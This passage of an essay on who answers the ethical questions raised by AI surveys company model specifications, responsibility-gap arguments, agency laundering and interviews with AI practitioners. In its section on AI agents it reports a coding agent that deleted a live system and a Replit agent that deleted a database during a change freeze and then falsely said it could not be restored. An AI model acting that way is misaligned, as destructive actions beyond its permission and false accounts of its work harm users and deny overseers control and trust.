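All three documents give customers wide freedom. Anthropic wants Claude to follow an unusual instruction if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it, much as a new employee would. But a customer cannot make Claude deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, or deceive users in ways that damage their interests. Anthropic says customers who accept its usage policy (its contractual rules on how people may use Claude) take on responsibility for appropriate use on their platforms. Hennis reports almost the same provision in Microsoft's draft.

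In its 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI also relied on the market. It gave customers broad latitude because those who restricted their users too much "will be less competitive in an open market". Competition may discourage customers from making a chatbot annoyingly strict, but it offers little protection to users who cannot see the restrictions. OpenAI acknowledged in the same document that users may not know what instructions its customers have given the model. It promised ChatGPT's users some openness about the important rules behind a model's behaviour but only encouraged its customers to offer the same, so a parent buying an AI teddy bear might not have that assurance.

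Users can change the remaining defaults. Anthropic, for example, lets users ask Claude for harsh feedback, or tell it to stop suggesting professional help if there is no sign of danger. In October 2026 OpenAI moved a rule about controlling side effects, the unintended results of a model's actions, from the fixed level to one that users can override. Mowshowitz regretted this, though the change may make little practical difference. This is an odd choice to give users, because an agent's side effects can affect other people.

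The new Model Spec is also unusually direct about paternalism. OpenAI writes that a model undermines human agency if it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". When someone is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that he could regret it, but must not treat its prediction of his later view as his decision. OpenAI has thus let the user decide whether to send the email, but has itself decided how hard the model may try to dissuade him.

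The companies treat the law differently. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI now puts more emphasis on preventing violations of applicable law when it explains the purpose of its fixed rules, which lets legislatures supply part of the content of those rules. As Hennis reads the draft, Microsoft leaves legal and contractual duties unchanged. Anthropic goes further than the law in places. It wants Claude to support checks on concentrated power even where no statute requires them, and to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately.

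No document can cover every case, so the companies also rely on the model's trained judgement. Anthropic says it generally prefers cultivating good values to imposing strict rules. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* likewise says that models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address. Mowshowitz still sees a contrast between OpenAI, which mainly writes rules of action, and Anthropic, which emphasises character. Under either approach, the model answers the questions that nobody answered in advance, and the developer chose the training that shapes those answers.

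Even labelling something a matter of style can be a value choice. OpenAI described much of what it removed in October as style guidance, and Mowshowitz objected that this guidance included an instruction to love humanity.

Companies sometimes give opposite answers to a question that neither the law nor the customer has settled. In its constitution, Anthropic treats it as uncertain whether Claude is conscious. Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, called it "really, really dangerous" to write such speculation into the document, according to eWeek's *Microsoft AI Chief Calls Claude Consciousness Speculation 'Dangerous'* (2026). People will ask chatbots whether they have feelings, and each possible reply, such as a confident denial, an admission of uncertainty or a change of subject, encourages users to treat the machine differently.

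### Power without election

The main objection is that builders become more powerful when they take responsibility for these choices. A company that says "we set the rules, and here they are" may come to believe it is entitled to set them, though under the democratic argument it is not. OpenAI made a related point about itself in March 2026, when it wrote that training models on its own view of what is good for society would put it in the position of adjudicating morality.

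One reply is that the company has this power whether or not it admits it. If the agency in the hiring example never changes the builder's default cut-off, the same people are rejected either way. If the builder admits to choosing the cut-off, applicants at least know whom to argue with.

This reply justifies defaults that a builder cannot avoid, but not every rule a company might like to impose. A developer has to give some answer when a user asks about euthanasia, but it doesn't have to stop customers from changing that answer. A fixed rule takes more power from others than a default they can easily change, so it needs a better justification than the company's own taste, such as preventing serious harm to outsiders. OpenAI seemed to accept something like this in 2025, when it said it preferred to put as many instructions as possible at the level that is easiest to override.

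Publishing the rules for a model's behaviour makes the company's remaining power easier to criticise. OpenAI (2024) released its first Model Spec so that people could "understand and discuss the practical choices involved in shaping model behavior". Mowshowitz added in *On OpenAI's Model Spec* that a published specification lets outsiders tell whether a bad response was intended. If an embarrassing answer follows from the specification, the company cannot call it a bug and has to defend the specification instead.

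However, what a company publishes may differ from what it sells. OpenAI said in 2025 that the public version of its Model Spec might not include every detail, and that its models did not yet fully reflect it. They still did not after the 2026 revision, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026). When Microsoft published its draft, it was not training any models on it, and it planned a revised version to guide development from 2027. Hennis also notes that the code does not cover other companies' models that Microsoft hosts, so a buyer has to find out which model each product uses.

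Developers have also tried asking the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, which produced 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. The organisers turned the popular statements into a constitution and trained an experimental model on it. This constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own by roughly half. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues report that the model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's rules and was about as capable.

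So public input need not make a model worse. But the organisers left out statements that divided the participants, such as whether to put the common good above individual rights. They therefore found what people already agreed on but got no public answer to the contested questions, where a mandate matters most.

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people in several countries and compared their preferences with its Model Spec. Respondents mostly agreed with the Spec. Where they did not, OpenAI adopted some changes and declined others, including wider freedom to produce political content tailored to particular audiences. It may have been right to decline that change, given the risk of mass manipulation. But the respondents could only advise, while OpenAI made the decisions, and the same was true of Microsoft's consultation.

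Outside reviewers can check whether a company follows its own written rules. Ahmed Ahmed, Kevin Klyman and colleagues did this for 16 models from six developers in *SpecEval* (2025). They turned more than 100 statements from the developers' documents into test requests and used the developers' own models to judge the replies. Models fell short by up to 20 per cent. Using a company's own model as the judge is a good answer to the complaint that outsiders have misread its rules, though that model may share the faults of the one it judges.

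Such a test can show that a model breaks a rule, but not whether the rule is good. To judge the rule, reviewers would need authority over the document itself. Facebook gave part of this kind of authority to its Oversight Board, which began hearing cases in 2020. The board's rulings on individual posts bind the company, but Facebook can reject its policy recommendations.

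## The view that no one can fairly be held responsible

A builder could admit that it chose every default in its product and still deny that it deserves blame for a particular harm. It could argue that the model learned its behaviour from data, and that nobody at the company wrote the harmful words or could have predicted them. If the customer and the user can say much the same, no person meets the conditions for responsibility, leaving a responsibility gap.

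### Matthias's argument

Andreas Matthias set out the argument in *The responsibility gap* in 2004. He starts with how people assign responsibility for ordinary objects such as candles. If a man burns down his house while using a candle normally, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is, because nobody expects candles to explode. More complicated machines come with a manual in which the manufacturer describes what the machine will do. This gives the operator control over the machine, and she accepts responsibility when she switches it on.

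Matthias thinks that learning machines break this arrangement.

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and had enough control to act differently.
2. A machine that keeps learning while in use changes the rules it acts on, in response to surroundings its maker never saw.
3. Neither the maker nor the operator can then predict or control what it will do in a particular case.
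4. It is therefore unfair to hold either of them responsible for some of the harm it causes.

He imagines a lift in an office tower that learns from the building's traffic. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer might be able to prove that waiting times will eventually reach a minimum. But the lift learns by trial and error, so it must make some errors, and the manufacturer cannot know which passengers will suffer.

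Matthias does not expect society to give up such machines, because simpler programs cannot explore planets or manage the elevators in a high-rise. He wants law and moral practice to find a way to deal with the gap. Society already has a way to deal with pure accidents. If a technician on Earth loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm through no fault of her own, nobody takes the blame and everyone shares the cost.

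The argument is weakest where it moves from a lack of control over particular cases to a lack of responsibility. Another of Matthias's examples is a system that looks for lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist. Its programmers made missed cancers very unlikely and accepted more false alarms in return. He thinks they chose correctly, and perhaps they did. They could not know which healthy patients would get a false alarm, but they decided that more of these patients would, just as a builder that sets a cut-off for job applicants decides how many suitable people to reject.

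Matthias comes close to conceding this in a footnote, where he says the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning. But he also says that knowing how often lifts go wrong does not help assign responsibility, because it does not rule out errors. That seems mistaken. A driver who runs red lights cannot predict which pedestrian he will hit, but we blame him because he knew he might hit someone.

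The argument also applies better to a lift that retrains itself than to a chatbot whose developer controls each update. OpenAI could not have predicted every flattering reply that GPT-4o gave in April 2025, but it was able to test the update before release and withdraw it afterwards.

### Sparrow on autonomous weapons

Matthias barely considers whether the machine itself could be responsible. Robert Sparrow (2007) does, in *Killer Robots*, an argument about autonomous weapons. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft makes no targeting error. It might have calculated, for example, that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would be charged with war crimes, so Sparrow asks who should stand trial when an AI does it.

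The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. A machine that learns can also make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged, and Sparrow compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer would be responsible if the weapon were merely inaccurate, as she is when an artillery shell lands off target. But if it chooses its own targets, she would be answering for decisions she did not control. We can hold the machine itself responsible only if we can punish it, and Sparrow doubts that a machine could suffer in a way that would count as punishment.

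He compares these weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but do not understand enough to be responsible themselves.

Sparrow believes that a war can be just only if someone can answer for the people killed in it. Otherwise an army treats its enemies "like vermin". He allows for occasional accidents, but concludes that it would be wrong to use a weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible. Matthias, by contrast, thinks we must accept the responsibility gap. On Sparrow's view, a supplier that says nobody can answer for what its weapon does has given a reason not to use it.

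Sparrow's argument requires a weapon that makes its own choices in some strong sense, and he admits that he cannot say exactly what that means. He thought the weapons of 2007 were still much like other long-range weapons. The officer's role raises another difficulty. If she has reason to think that the aircraft might bomb surrendering soldiers, she is reckless to send it. Otherwise, the bombing looks like one of the accidents that he tolerates. In *The Soldier's Share*, Kevin Schieman likewise argues that our existing moral understanding of war is enough to assign blame for wrongful killing by such weapons.

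### Four kinds of gap

Matthias and Sparrow are mainly concerned with blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AI can also leave people without explanations, or without anyone trying to prevent harm.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame | A crash involving an automated car that no one person could have predicted or prevented |
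| Moral accountability | Anyone who can explain their own part to others | A doctor who cannot give a patient the reasons for a diagnosis |
| Public accountability | A public body that can explain its decisions to citizens | A government that relies on a private company's AI |
| Active responsibility | People who know that they should prevent harm, and are able and motivated to do so | Engineers who look only at a system's technical benefits |

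Learning machines are only one cause of these gaps. The problem of many hands can produce them in a large bureaucracy that uses no AI, and a company can add to them by keeping its software secret.

Deferral can create a gap in active responsibility. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a manager at an IT company who sincerely believes her products benefit the public, and that it is not her job to limit their effects on people's privacy, well-being or political freedom. If her customers think it is not their job either, nobody looks for problems. A toymaker might assume that the developer of an AI model has made it safe for children, while the developer assumes the toymaker will do so.

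Deferral can also leave people without explanations. A welfare office that cannot say why its software stopped someone's payments may send that person to the contractor that supplied the software, and the contractor may refuse to discuss how it works. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality* (2018), which describes contractors for US states that could not or would not explain such failures.

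It is much harder for a company to create a gap in culpability by deferring. If the company knows that its model talks to children about sex, and the company could stop this, it still has that knowledge and control after announcing that toymakers are responsible. If it doesn't know because it never looked, it is to blame for not looking, unless it had good reason to think that someone competent was looking. A company that lets anyone download its model gives up control, but it makes that decision while it still has control.

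### Objections to the argument

Some critics deny that responsibility requires knowledge and control. Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, call these conditions a "red herring", because cognitive science shows that people also have limited understanding of, and control over, what they do. We hold one another responsible anyway, partly because this teaches people to act better. On this view, a developer that cannot fully explain its model is in much the same position as the rest of us, and blaming it may lead it to find out more. Vallor and Vierkant do think something is missing with AI, because machines are not vulnerable to our anger and disappointment in the way that people are.

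Others accept that responsibility requires control but deny that unpredictable machines are beyond our control. John Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* describes several such replies, including comparisons with supervising other people and keeping trained animals. A dog's owner cannot predict when it will bite, but she decides whether to let it off the lead in a playground. This is probably the best reply to Matthias, since for most AI products someone decides where to use them and can switch them off.

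In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. As Danaher explains the argument, if we can trace a harm to some person, that person is responsible and there is no gap. If we cannot, and the machine is not a fitting target of blame either, it is a mistake to demand that anyone take the blame. Tigard also thinks that responsibility is flexible enough for some forms of it to apply to some machines.

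Tigard's argument about blame can hold even if all of Matthias's premises are true, because he rejects the idea that something is missing whenever no one is to blame. We don't look for a culprit after an earthquake, for example. But people sell and install machines, which isn't true of earthquakes. Someone injured by a machine still needs an explanation and perhaps money, whether or not we call the lack of these a gap.

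Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, accept that there are gaps in blame but think we already live with them. Bridges occasionally collapse even when everyone takes reasonable care. Simpson and Müller would tolerate AI failures if its makers kept them as rare as the technology allows and reduced both the risk to each person and the total risk. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this assumes we know what reasonable care is. Engineers have standards for bridges, but the standards for AI are still in dispute. Somebody has to set them and decide how much risk to accept, which is a normative question, so a harm can result from someone's value choice even if nobody deserves blame for it.

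Another reply is that people can take responsibility without having been at fault. A host may pay the hospital bill of a guest who trips on her perfectly good staircase, without thinking she did anything wrong. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* proposes that those who help design or use an opaque medical system similarly take responsibility for the gaps it creates. The alternative is to reject such systems, but that could seriously harm patients if the systems make fewer mistakes than doctors.

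This proposal conflicts with Matthias's demand for control, at least where responsibility consists of explaining, apologising and paying. It would not satisfy Sparrow, who wants someone to deserve punishment. It also depends on people accepting responsibility voluntarily. The companies most eager to defer to others are presumably the least likely to volunteer, so the law may have to require it.

### Danaher's case for some gaps

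Danaher agrees that there are responsibility gaps but thinks we should welcome some of them when we face tragic choices, in which moral duties conflict and any decision leaves one unfulfilled. For example, a doctor may have an 80-year-old and a 50-year-old patient and only enough time to save one. She may feel guilty whatever she does, and if she passes the decision to a colleague, he bears the distress instead. A machine feels no distress, but people get the full benefit of handing it the choice only if nobody then blames them for its decision.

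His conditions for this are that the system must be reliable and take account of the moral trade-offs, and that people should not use it so often that they lose the ability to make hard choices themselves. An insurance fund could compensate anyone who suffers serious, unexpected harm.

Ezio Di Nucci objects that hospital managers who let a machine allocate treatment are as responsible for the result as if they had allocated it themselves. Danaher replies that a decision to delegate can be blameless even if the outcome is painful, as when two sides in a dispute go to an arbitrator. He also thinks nobody should blame the managers for a truly tragic choice, even if they make it themselves.

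Danaher is persuasive about guilt but less persuasive about who decides what counts. A system that ranks patients gives a weight, possibly zero, to their age and chance of survival, and someone chose or accepted those weights. He suggests that in tragic cases an opaque system may sometimes be better because it does not make the trade-offs explicit. This would hide a value choice from the patients it affects. A published triage rule could also ease the burden on the doctor on duty, and it would give patients something to challenge.

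### AI agents

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, resemble Matthias's machines more closely than chatbots do. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that the word "autonomous" causes confusion. Engineers call a system autonomous if it works without a prompt at each step. Kant used the word for the capacity to act on moral principles that one has endorsed. Only autonomy in Kant's sense could make an agent morally responsible, but a company can benefit from the confusion when it blames a failure on "autonomous behaviour".

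One of their cases is an outage at Amazon in December 2025. Kiro, the company's coding agent, was supposed to fix a defect in a service called AWS Cost Explorer. It decided to delete the live system and rebuild it, and customers in mainland China lost the service for 13 hours. Amazon called this "user error" because the engineer involved had broader permissions than they should have had.

Medsker and Virmani reply that no human could have prevented the failure. But somebody could have denied Kiro permission to delete the system, even if perhaps nobody could have stopped it once it started. Amazon also had a rule requiring two people's approval but had not extended it to AI agents. So this was hardly a responsibility gap. The dispute is over whether the engineer or the people who designed the permissions and the approval rule should answer for the failure. Medsker and Virmani themselves advise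 giving agents the narrowest permissions they need, which assumes that someone can prevent such failures.

In another 2025 case, a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's database during a freeze on changes, then incorrectly told him that he could not restore it. Replit's chief executive later announced safeguards, including automatically separating development systems from live ones. The company could have added these safeguards earlier, even though it could not have predicted that particular deletion.

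A gap in responsibility is more plausible when an agent has no owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that earns enough to pay for its servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If programmers around the world contributed to its open-source code, anyone it harms may have nobody to sue. The paper proposes a remedy based on maritime law, which lets a court seize a ship and sell it to pay a claim when the owner does not appear. A court could similarly treat the agent as a legal person and take its money or halt its software.

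Sparrow thought that we could hold a machine responsible only if it could suffer. Leibo and colleagues drop this requirement because they see personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society assigns for practical reasons. The comparison with ships is limited, however, because a ship is valuable while an agent may own almost nothing, so its victim could win in court and still go unpaid. If courts also extended the remedy to agents with living owners, those owners could use the agent's legal personhood to protect themselves.

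### How a gap differs from a deferral

A responsibility gap means that no one qualifies as responsible, whereas a company that defers is claiming that someone else should answer the ethical question. The two claims are easy to confuse because both let the company avoid answering, but they require different evidence.

A developer that defers to parents has to show that the parents have the knowledge, power and mandate to decide. If it claims instead that there is a responsibility gap, it has to show that no one in the chain, including itself, could have foreseen or prevented the harm.

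The two claims can also undermine each other. Suppose a developer tells toymakers that they are responsible for what children hear. A toy then harms a child, and the developer says that nobody could have predicted the model's reply. If that is true, the toymaker did not know enough to prevent the harm, and the developer should not have relied on the toymaker to do so. If the toymaker could have predicted the reply, there is no gap in responsibility.

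A developer that leaves an ethical question to someone plainly unable to deal with it can be responsible for that decision, even though it may look as if no one is responsible when that party does nothing. Some philosophers think that AI usually leaves too many people responsible for a harm rather than too few.

### Agency laundering

People who are responsible for something can use talk of responsibility gaps to avoid admitting it. Rubel, Castro and Pham called this kind of evasion "agency laundering" in their 2019 paper *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*. In their simplest example, which doesn't involve a computer, the chair of a university department wants to abolish courses on phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed in, and has the authority to do so. To avoid angering the colleagues who teach the courses, she hands the decision to a committee that she knows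 will abolish them. When those colleagues complain, she tells them the committee decided.

Under their definition, a person launders her agency when five things are true.

1. She is morally responsible for some matter.
2. She ensures that another person, process or machine plays a part in causing what happens.
3. She suggests that its actions have a morally relevant quality, such as neutrality or reliability.
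4. By doing this, she obscures how far she caused the result herself.
5. She therefore fails to account properly for events for which she is responsible.

The name comes from money laundering, in which a criminal mixes illegal cash with the takings of a legitimate business.

Rubel and colleagues consider Facebook a clear case. In 2017 journalists at ProPublica found that they could aim advertisements at people with anti-Semitic affiliations, and that Facebook's automated system suggested additional racist categories. Facebook promised changes but denied responsibility for what had already happened, citing the complexity of its system. Rubel and colleagues reply that Facebook offered these categories to advertisers as relevant, and saved money by not paying people to check them.

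Laundering differs from a responsibility gap, in which nobody is responsible, because the launderer was responsible all along. A company can defer without laundering if it hands over a decision openly and says which parts it is still responsible for. But a company that leaves a privacy setting "up to users", knowing that few will change the default it prefers, behaves much like the chair with her committee.

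Danaher considers whether his defence of responsibility gaps would encourage laundering. He replies that if nobody ought to take responsibility for a tragic choice, there is nothing to launder. He concedes that dishonest people will claim their choices were tragic, so he wants open discussion before anyone delegates such a choice to a machine. Few commercial decisions would count as tragic, and whether to help advertisers find anti-Semites was not a tragic dilemma for Facebook.

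AI also makes this excuse more believable than a committee does. Klenk (2025) argues in *The Ethics of Generative AI* that generative AI invites people to experience its output as the work of an agent with intentions, even if they know the AI has none. Someone who feels that a chatbot lied to her may blame the model, as some of Shi and colleagues' participants did, and not ask who trained it.

### The moral crumple zone

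A company can also let the blame fall on a person who had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here the human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology.

Her main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the plane's speed, and the autopilot disconnected. The confused pilots put the plane into a stall and never recovered from it. Much of the commentary blamed them, and they did make serious mistakes. But automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and they had to take over when the speed readings were unreliable.

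Efforts to avoid a responsibility gap can create a moral crumple zone. Sparrow acknowledged that an army could always declare the commanding officer responsible for whatever an autonomous weapon did, but objected that the army might then punish her for things she could not control.

Companies often respond to worries about AI agents by promising that a person will approve important actions. Medsker and Virmani warn that this can work as a "liability shield", because the person who approved the action gets the blame instead of the company that built the agent. They say a reviewer needs to know why the agent proposes an action, what data it used and whether anyone can reverse the result. The reviewer also needs enough time to think and a way to refuse that is built into the system. Replit's customer, by contrast, had only told the agent not to make changes, and it made them anyway.

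If a hospital gives a nurse ten seconds to approve each AI recommendation and does not show her the reasons, she has neither the knowledge nor the power to decide. Her approval does not relieve the hospital of responsibility for the recommendations it acts on.

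## What people who build AI say about whose job ethics is

A company's public position on ethics usually comes from its executives, lawyers and press office. The engineers and product managers who build its systems may see things differently, and since 2020 several groups of researchers have interviewed them. Most interviewees agreed that AI raises ethical questions. Many thought somebody else should answer those questions, but they disagreed about who. Some thought the job was at least partly their own.

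### Lawmakers, employers, clients, users and machines

For *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, Orr and Davis (2020) interviewed 21 practitioners in Australia, seven each from universities, government and private companies. The practitioners' projects included government chatbots, self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. Orr and Davis asked them to describe their work from start to finish and say where ethics came into it, but deliberately did not define "ethics".

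All 21 practitioners regarded ethics as an important part of their work, but they assigned most of the responsibility for it to people earlier or later in the process. Lawmakers, employers and clients came earlier and set the limits. For one public-sector practitioner, the main question was "is this legal?", while "is it ethical?" was too "nebulous" to take priority. Another relied on the standards of their employer, "a highly, highly ethical company", but could not remember what the letters in its motto stood for. A third said of project decisions that "ultimately, it's up to the client".

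The practitioners kept some responsibility for themselves because they understood the technology and their clients did not. An academic said there was always someone "telling you what to do, not how to do it", but the two are hard to separate. One practitioner described managers who tell data scientists only to maximise profit or clicks. The company's advertisements then end up on a neo-Nazi site because people there click on them so often, which "nobody really wanted". The managers left only the method to the data scientists, but the method included a value choice about where the advertisements could appear.

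The practitioners passed responsibility for a released product to users and to the machine. One said that tools are neutral and compared himself to a gunmaker. Another imagined defending a medical system that had killed someone. He would say that his team had not been negligent, that the system was very complicated and that "sometimes accidents happen".

Deferring to a client can be reasonable, since the client can cancel the project. But a private-sector practitioner told Orr and Davis that accountability never came up in discussions with clients, who "don't understand what they don't understand". In that case the client has the power to decide and the practitioner has the knowledge, so each has a reason to hold the other responsible.

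### How modular design splits knowledge

Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers in North America, Asia, Europe and Africa. They came from eight companies, three universities and six open-source projects, and all but one were men. The engineers readily acknowledged that AI could cause harm, but nearly always thought dealing with it was a job for someone outside their team.

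Widder and Nafus trace this partly to modularity, the practice of building a large program out of self-contained parts. Each part, or module, hides its workings behind an interface that specifies what to send it and what it will send back, so other programmers can use it without knowing how it works. Programmers have worked this way since the 1970s because it lets many people build a system that none of them could understand in full.

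A security system that detects people at the edge of a power plant might start with a university researcher who publishes a method. An open-source project then turns it into a ready-trained model, and a contractor adapts the model to the plant's cameras. If someone asks whether the system will raise more false alarms about some groups of people than others, the researcher may know what kinds of mistakes the method makes but not where anyone will use it. The contractor knows the site but may not know whose pictures went into the training data. Neither can learn what they are missing from an interface that lists image formats and outputs. Widder (2023) writes in *AI supply chains make it easy to disavow ethical accountability* that the supply chain "fractures the knowledge that would be needed" to think about ethics, which also makes it harder for people to feel responsible.

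The engineers thought that control increased as a component got closer to a particular use. One who worked on general-purpose tools compared himself to the maker of a pipe-making machine that a customer uses to make gun barrels. He did not know how he could prevent the harm, "because I didn't make the gun". Another, who had built a machine-translation demonstration from existing parts, knew that its translations might be biased but thought the "final responsibility lies at the client's side".

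By that reasoning, the people closest to the customer should accept the most responsibility, but this was only partly the case. A technical lead at a company that makes virtual-reality software for defence clients said his firm would always check who its customers were, but he was glad that colleagues dealt with them because he could "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

Companies also divide up the ethics work. One engineer said he did no work on responsible AI because nobody had given him time for it. A user experience researcher, whose job included talking to customers, thought he might fill in an ethics assessment better than an engineer, but said "it was not my role". Some teams gave the paperwork to contractors. A student building software to detect cancer did not know what the X-ray machine looked like, so he could not judge the limits of his own data.

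Modularity can't be the whole explanation. Widder and Nafus acknowledge the profit motive, and their interviews can't show whether an engineer simply lacks knowledge or prefers not to have it. A company could also divide up its work and still make a particular person responsible for each ethical question. But the engineers' jobs seem to affect what they notice. One engineer, who worked on a general-purpose framework, found it hard when acquaintances asked whether he was helping drones kill people. He felt he couldn't deny it, because people had used AI for that.

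### Located accountability

Widder and Nafus propose an alternative based on the work of the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who studied technology design at Xerox for many years. In 2002 she argued that designers should see their work as "entry into the networks of working relations" that connect them to everyone else who makes and uses the system, rather than as making a device and handing it over. The resulting duty, which she called located accountability, is for each person to answer for what they can see and do from their own position, and for their dealings with the people next to them.

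This requires less of engineers than an ethics checklist that requires them to foresee every misuse, but more than modularity, under which they need to consider only their own module.

One engineer came close to practising it. A client had asked her team for what it called "object tracking" in a garment factory. In the client's videos, she saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night, and she realised the software would report them as doing nothing whenever they took a break. Her team kept giving the project a low priority until the client withdrew. She had no control over the factory, but she knew what the software would do there and could delay it.

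Another team removed parts of its software that would have made it easy to turn face detection, which finds a face in a picture, into face recognition, which identifies the person. A determined customer could still train a recognition model, but it would take more work. Engineers who say they cannot control what others do with their software are often right, but they may still be able to make harmful uses harder.

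Widder and Nafus suggest several ways to build on this. Companies could keep their modules but specify who answers which ethical question, and attach notes on a model's flaws for each later user to add to. Customers could ask suppliers how they obtained their data and what they paid the people who labelled it, and write the answers into contracts. Most radically, companies could give up modularity and build each system with the people it will affect. One team in North Carolina met community health workers weekly for 19 months, and then every two weeks for another six, while creating a patient intake form. Few companies would accept that pace. But the less demanding options do not guarantee the people affected a say, and neither did the garment team's delay. The workers in the videos presumably never heard of the project, and another supplier could have taken it on.

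### Customer, design and ethics

Practitioners also differ in how they reason about hard cases. *From Values to Frameworks* (Roberts and Zarrin, 2025) presented three invented dilemmas to 11 people who develop, market or sell AI agents, in half-hour interviews of ten questions. In one, a sales agent uses legal but aggressive tactics and complaints rise sharply. In another, an agent that assigns jobs to field workers favours people who will work irregular hours, who tend to be men, younger workers and people without children. In the third, an agent that buys supplies switches to suppliers with lower emissions, and the customer complains about delays and higher costs.

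The study's designers expected participants to weigh values such as fairness and privacy, but most of them rarely did. Roberts and Zarrin sorted the participants' reasoning into three frameworks, which they call customer-centric, design-centric and ethics-centric.

People who reasoned in a customer-centric way asked what was legal, what was good for business and what the customer wanted. They tended to see AI as a neutral tool. One software engineer asked, "If I use OneNote to map a robbery is it OneNote's fault?" People who reason this way leave ethical questions to the customer or the law.

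People who reason in a design-centric way look for a technical safeguard, a setting or a human reviewer. Another software engineer wanted a human to make "the final decision". That can be a good answer, as long as the reviewer does not become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for the failures of a system they had little control over.

Practitioners who reasoned in an ethics-centric way thought that builders had duties beyond the law and company policy. "It doesn't need to be illegal to be wrong," a product manager said. These practitioners took responsibility for ethical questions, but that does not give them a mandate to answer for everyone else. In a 2022 survey that Roberts and Zarrin set out to extend, AI practitioners gave more priority to fairness, inclusiveness and dignity, while the US public gave more to safety, privacy and performance. Engineers who follow their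 own values may therefore build something the public would not choose.

Most participants relied mainly on one framework. The product manager who said something could be wrong without being illegal used ethics-centric reasoning for eight of the ten questions. People in technical jobs leaned towards design-centric reasoning, while product managers were split between customers and ethics, but 11 people are far too few to establish a pattern. The categories are also loose. For example, Roberts and Zarrin quote an engineering manager to illustrate design-centric reasoning, then describe the same person as consistently customer-focused.

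### Blaming the data and trusting the market

In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) studied the broader question of how people make sense of AI. They analysed newspaper articles and social media posts, and did 57 interviews with 44 AI professionals they found through LinkedIn. They held 30 of the interviews in 2021 and 27 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Participants found it difficult to say who was responsible for AI's effects on society.

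Participants most often blamed the data. One of them, Paul, said, "There's no such thing as bias in an AI." He thought that an AI given bad data would produce biased results, but that this was not the AI's doing. People still choose the data and decide whether to release a model trained on it, even if the software is not at fault. Manish told his fellow developers that "[we] can't blindly close our eyes" to this. Divya said that no specific group was necessarily responsible, but that only developers knew enough about the data to remove the bias.

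Anthis and colleagues also asked about trade-offs, such as accuracy against fairness. Participants consistently thought that other people and institutions should make them. Marco, who held a senior position in AI policy, described telling people that they would have to choose between competing goals and assuring them, "We will not be holding either choice against you." This answer would have been little help to the Australian practitioners who looked to lawmakers for limits.

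Some participants denied that there was any trade-off. One of them, Davood, trusted the market. In his experience, a company whose model was not ethically trustworthy would struggle to make money because "Nobody's going to basically use it." One of Orr and Davis's participants similarly hoped that the public would avoid untrustworthy companies. If they are right, engineers can leave ethics to competition, because unethical products will fail.

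But competition does little for people who aren't part of the sale, such as tenants whom a screening tool wrongly rejects. Anthis and colleagues also interviewed Erik, whose company the government had offered a project to automate a university's scholarship decisions. He blocked it because he thought it was a very bad idea, even though this was apparently against his own financial interest.

### Developers who feel responsible

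*Excuses, excuses* (2025), a philosophical article in the journal *AI and Society*, draws on earlier studies of developers rather than new interviews. It compares what developers said in those studies with the excuses that Dennis Thompson and Helen Nissenbaum associated with the problem of many hands. But it also argues that developers see themselves as responsible for more than their assigned role, and that they lack "a robust community to whom they can submit their choices" and a workplace in which they can act on their judgement.

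The article draws on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who in a 1999 essay imagined a railway official whose job was to make the trains run on time. When the official was new, his superiors told him to take no notice of what the trains carried. Later the trains carried munitions, and Jews on their way to extermination camps. The official said afterwards that he did not know, and that it was not for someone in his position to know. MacIntyre thought people like him were still guilty, because they had helped keep their own role so narrow. But he also thought that people can judge their role from outside it only if they have others to whom they can explain their decisions and who will question them.

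Unlike doctors, software developers mostly have no professional code, or colleagues bound by one, to appeal to when they doubt an instruction. Tricia Griffin, who wrote her PhD thesis on AI developers, wants people to treat them as professionals who make moral decisions with their code, according to Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects*. *The Ethical Agency of AI Developers* draws on interviews with 40 developers that covered their own agency and the ethics of their working environment.

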